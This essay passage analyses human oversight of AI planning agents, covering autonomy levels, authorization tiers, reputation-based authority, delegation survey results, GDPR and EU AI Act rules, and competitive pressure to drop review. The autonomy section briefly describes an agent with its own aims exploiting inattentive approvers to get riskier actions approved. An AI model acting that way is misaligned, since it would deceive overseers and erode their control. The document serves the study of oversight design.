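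Choices about values don't fit the formula well because there may be no agreed fact that makes a plan bad. Suppose the hospital could finish two weeks sooner if the night staff lost their leave. A planner can estimate how many people each option affects, but it can't determine from the database how much their leave matters. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify the values, with repeated feedback. Before the planner starts, the director can rule out cancelling leave or state how much delay she would accept to avoid it. But she may be the wrong person to ask, since the night staff know more about what they would be giving up.

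Technical plans that only an expert can check present the opposite problem. They have right answers, but the director may not recognise them. She can pass the pharmacy's part to a pharmacist if the stakes justify the pharmacist's time. She can also ask for a plan that is easier to check. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call *contract-first decomposition*, nobody hands over a task until there is a precise way to verify its result, and a task that is too hard to verify is split further. "Migrate the pharmacy" might become 30 smaller tasks, each with a test that software can run. The director would still need an expert to confirm that passing all 30 tests means the pharmacy works.

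### Published levels of autonomy

Several published schemes sort AI systems by how much they may do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they share the work |
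| 3 | Consultant | The agent drafts a plan, revises it after the user comments, and carries it out |
| 4 | Approver | The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and the user approves only certain actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and acts, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

A human decides on the AI's plan at levels 2 and 3. At the approver level, despite its name, the human sees the plan but has no say in it until the agent gets stuck or reaches an action that needs a signature. A hospital that keeps "human approval" may therefore have given up the most important decision, whether the plan is the right one.

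Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They think level 1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions. Level 5 may be justified in a closed simulation, or where users have been shown to make the result worse. The formula for review gives much the same answers, since review by a user who seldom catches faults and often refuses good plans does more harm than good.

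They are wary of level 4 because users may stop paying attention and approve everything, and an agent with aims of its own might use that to win approval for steadily riskier actions. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may work, given its model, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. The body could first test the agent without a user, then add help each round until it succeeded. But an agent that succeeded alone would be rated level 5, so the test measures what an agent can do rather than what its designers allow it to do. A hospital would also need to know whether the agent stops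 when it reaches an action that requires approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) classifies AI systems by what they may do, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels classify them by what the user does. At A0 the system may only observe. At A1 it may propose actions but cannot cause them, at A2 it may act after approval, and at A3 it may act alone within set limits. At A4 it may also pass some of its authority to other systems. Feng and colleagues' levels don't directly capture the distinction between A1 and A2. At A1 somebody else must carry out the system's plan, so tricking a tired director into approving it isn't enough to put it into effect. But A2 covers both a system whose overseer rewrites every plan and one whose overseer simply approves them all, a difference that only the user-based levels would show.

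Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks by eleven characteristics rather than assigning each agent a single level. These include how much failure would matter, how easily someone can check the result and how reversible it is. The same planner might then replace printers on its own but need approval to change anything in the pharmacy. This fits the formula better than a single level per agent, because both the losses and the detection rate vary by task.

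### Letting authority grow with the record

An organisation can also give an AI system more authority as it proves reliable. Tomašev and colleagues propose that systems with little record should face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. A system whose reputation suddenly dropped would automatically lose its permissions. They recognise that a system could build its record by accepting only easy tasks.

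Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns growing authority into a formula:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × the organisation's own recommendation.

The weight α given to the AI's recommendation lies between 0 and 1 and changes with evidence about the AI's reliability. If the planner recommends running both record systems for 70 days, the hospital's usual method gives 50 days, and α is 0.25, the hospital runs both for 55 days. The AI's stated confidence isn't enough to raise α, because it can state high confidence and still be wrong.

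Dixon compared this approach with five simpler rules in simulations. The approach scored best on the paper's own measure when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly shrank the AI's influence did better. Averaging suits quantities better than yes-or-no choices. For example, a hospital can't move only a quarter of its pharmacy's authority to a new database.

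Giving an AI more authority as it builds a good record works for small, frequent decisions but hardly at all for rare, large ones, because larger potential losses require a longer record. If reviews catch 50% of bad plans and a bad plan costs 10,000, reviews stop being worth their cost when fewer than about 1% of plans are bad. To be 95% sure that the rate is that low, the hospital needs to check about 300 plans in a row and find them all sound. If a bad plan would cost 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the hospital needs about 3,000 sound plans in a row. A hospital may replace enough printers to reach 300, but it will not move its pharmacy often enough to reach 3,000. Even for printers, the count may have to start again when the vendor replaces the model.

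### What people want to delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. The survey covered 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person judged one scenario from each area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). Professional work averaged 1.96, physical health 1.95 and mental health 1.51. Across all areas, people chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16%.

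People who trusted the AI more, expected to save money, or had already used AI for the task wanted it to do more. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. How much a task affected other people's well-being made no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for these and other factors. These preferences are therefore a poor substitute for estimating the harm a bad decision could do, especially to others.

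Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. Their evidence is stronger for involvement than for approval. People asked the AI to help or work alongside them in 66.2% of the 2,156 usable written answers about how it should do a task, but explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. For example, one person wanted the AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Others may have taken approval for granted, since the question didn't mention it. People who wanted no AI at all didn't answer the question.

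All the participants had used AI before, about 62% viewed it positively, and just over half were under 35, so they don't represent the US public. They were also mostly thinking about their own trips and messages, so even if they would let an AI book a flight, that doesn't mean they would let one decide which hospital ward loses nurses.

### When the law counts a decision as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, so it matters whether a human really decided. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret the details of how it was calculated.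 It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have had one to give. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises it with suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception.

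In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority but the score had most of the real authority, and the court went by real authority. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the banker just follows the scores, since they may nearly always be right, so a better test is what she does when a score is wrong.

A plan for moving records doesn't normally make decisions about a particular person, so Article 22 wouldn't usually apply to it. The hospital would face greater legal risk if the planner ranked nurses for redundancy and a manager dismissed whoever came last. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions targets dismissals of this kind. An employer could respond to any such ban by having a manager sign every dismissal the system recommends, so the protection depends on whether a signature counts as a human decision. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a court would look at how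 strongly the manager relied on the ranking.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. These abilities make a real human decision possible but don't guarantee one, as the plan-then-execute study showed.

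The requirement doesn't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the 2027 date covers AI for employment and credit assessment, and the 2028 date covers medical devices.

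### Whether the human role can survive competition

An organisation may drop a review, even a worthwhile one, because its rivals have dropped theirs. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), a short talk by a co-founder of OpenAI, considers a future in which AI systems do what people intend and outperform them at nearly every job. Companies run by AI could then decide much faster than those run by people, which would create strong pressure to hand over control.

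Schulman proposed that AI systems should refuse to take consequential actions, such as firing someone or making a large payment, until a human had understood the reasons, benefits and drawbacks and given approval. The AI might need to teach the reviewer the background and even quiz her. Suppose this raised the share of bad plans the reviewer caught from 50% to 80%, but also raised the value of the time she spent from 30 to 300. If 2% of plans were bad, the extra time would be worthwhile only if a bad plan caused a loss of more than 45,000. The quiz is therefore best kept for large decisions, as Schulman intended.

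He called the idea deeply flawed. People would want to abandon it because it slows everything down, and he thought a worse problem was that regulators would use it to protect jobs. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Requiring people to approve every printer plan would have the same fault, since the reviews would cost far more than they saved.

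A worthwhile review can still be profitable under competition. If the hospital bears the whole loss from bad plans, it gains 50.2 from each review, and a rival that skips reviews is worse off. But if patients bear 60% of the loss, each review saves the hospital only 40 and costs it 49.8, so it does better without them. Rare disasters have a similar effect. If one plan in 10,000 causes a catastrophe, a company that skips reviews and carries out 500 plans a year can expect to go 20 years between catastrophes. Until one happens, its rivals see only that it is faster and cheaper.

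Tomašev and colleagues expect competing AI agents to skip expensive safety checks for this reason. They call for *safety floors*, which are mandatory checks for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. A floor requires every competitor to do the same checks, so none can gain an advantage by skipping them. Floors would do the most good where outsiders bear the losses, and Schulman's objection is a reason to limit them to those tasks.

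*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and those that keep relying on people may lose out to those that don't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less to fear from a strike. On this view, the hospital's director could review every plan carefully and still lose influence, because the hospital's funders and suppliers increasingly answer to systems in which she plays no part.

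One reply is that AI systems that really served people would warn them about this and help them respond. People would also own companies and vote, so they could pay for slower, human-controlled institutions. But each owner who does so bears the cost alone, while the benefit depends on what other owners do. Good advice doesn't remove that problem, although it could help people agree on common rules before they lose the power to enforce them.

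AI companies have a mixed record of restraint so far. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, citing its rivals, while OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a planned launch. People still decide on releases, and releases are so rare that removing people from the decision would save little time.
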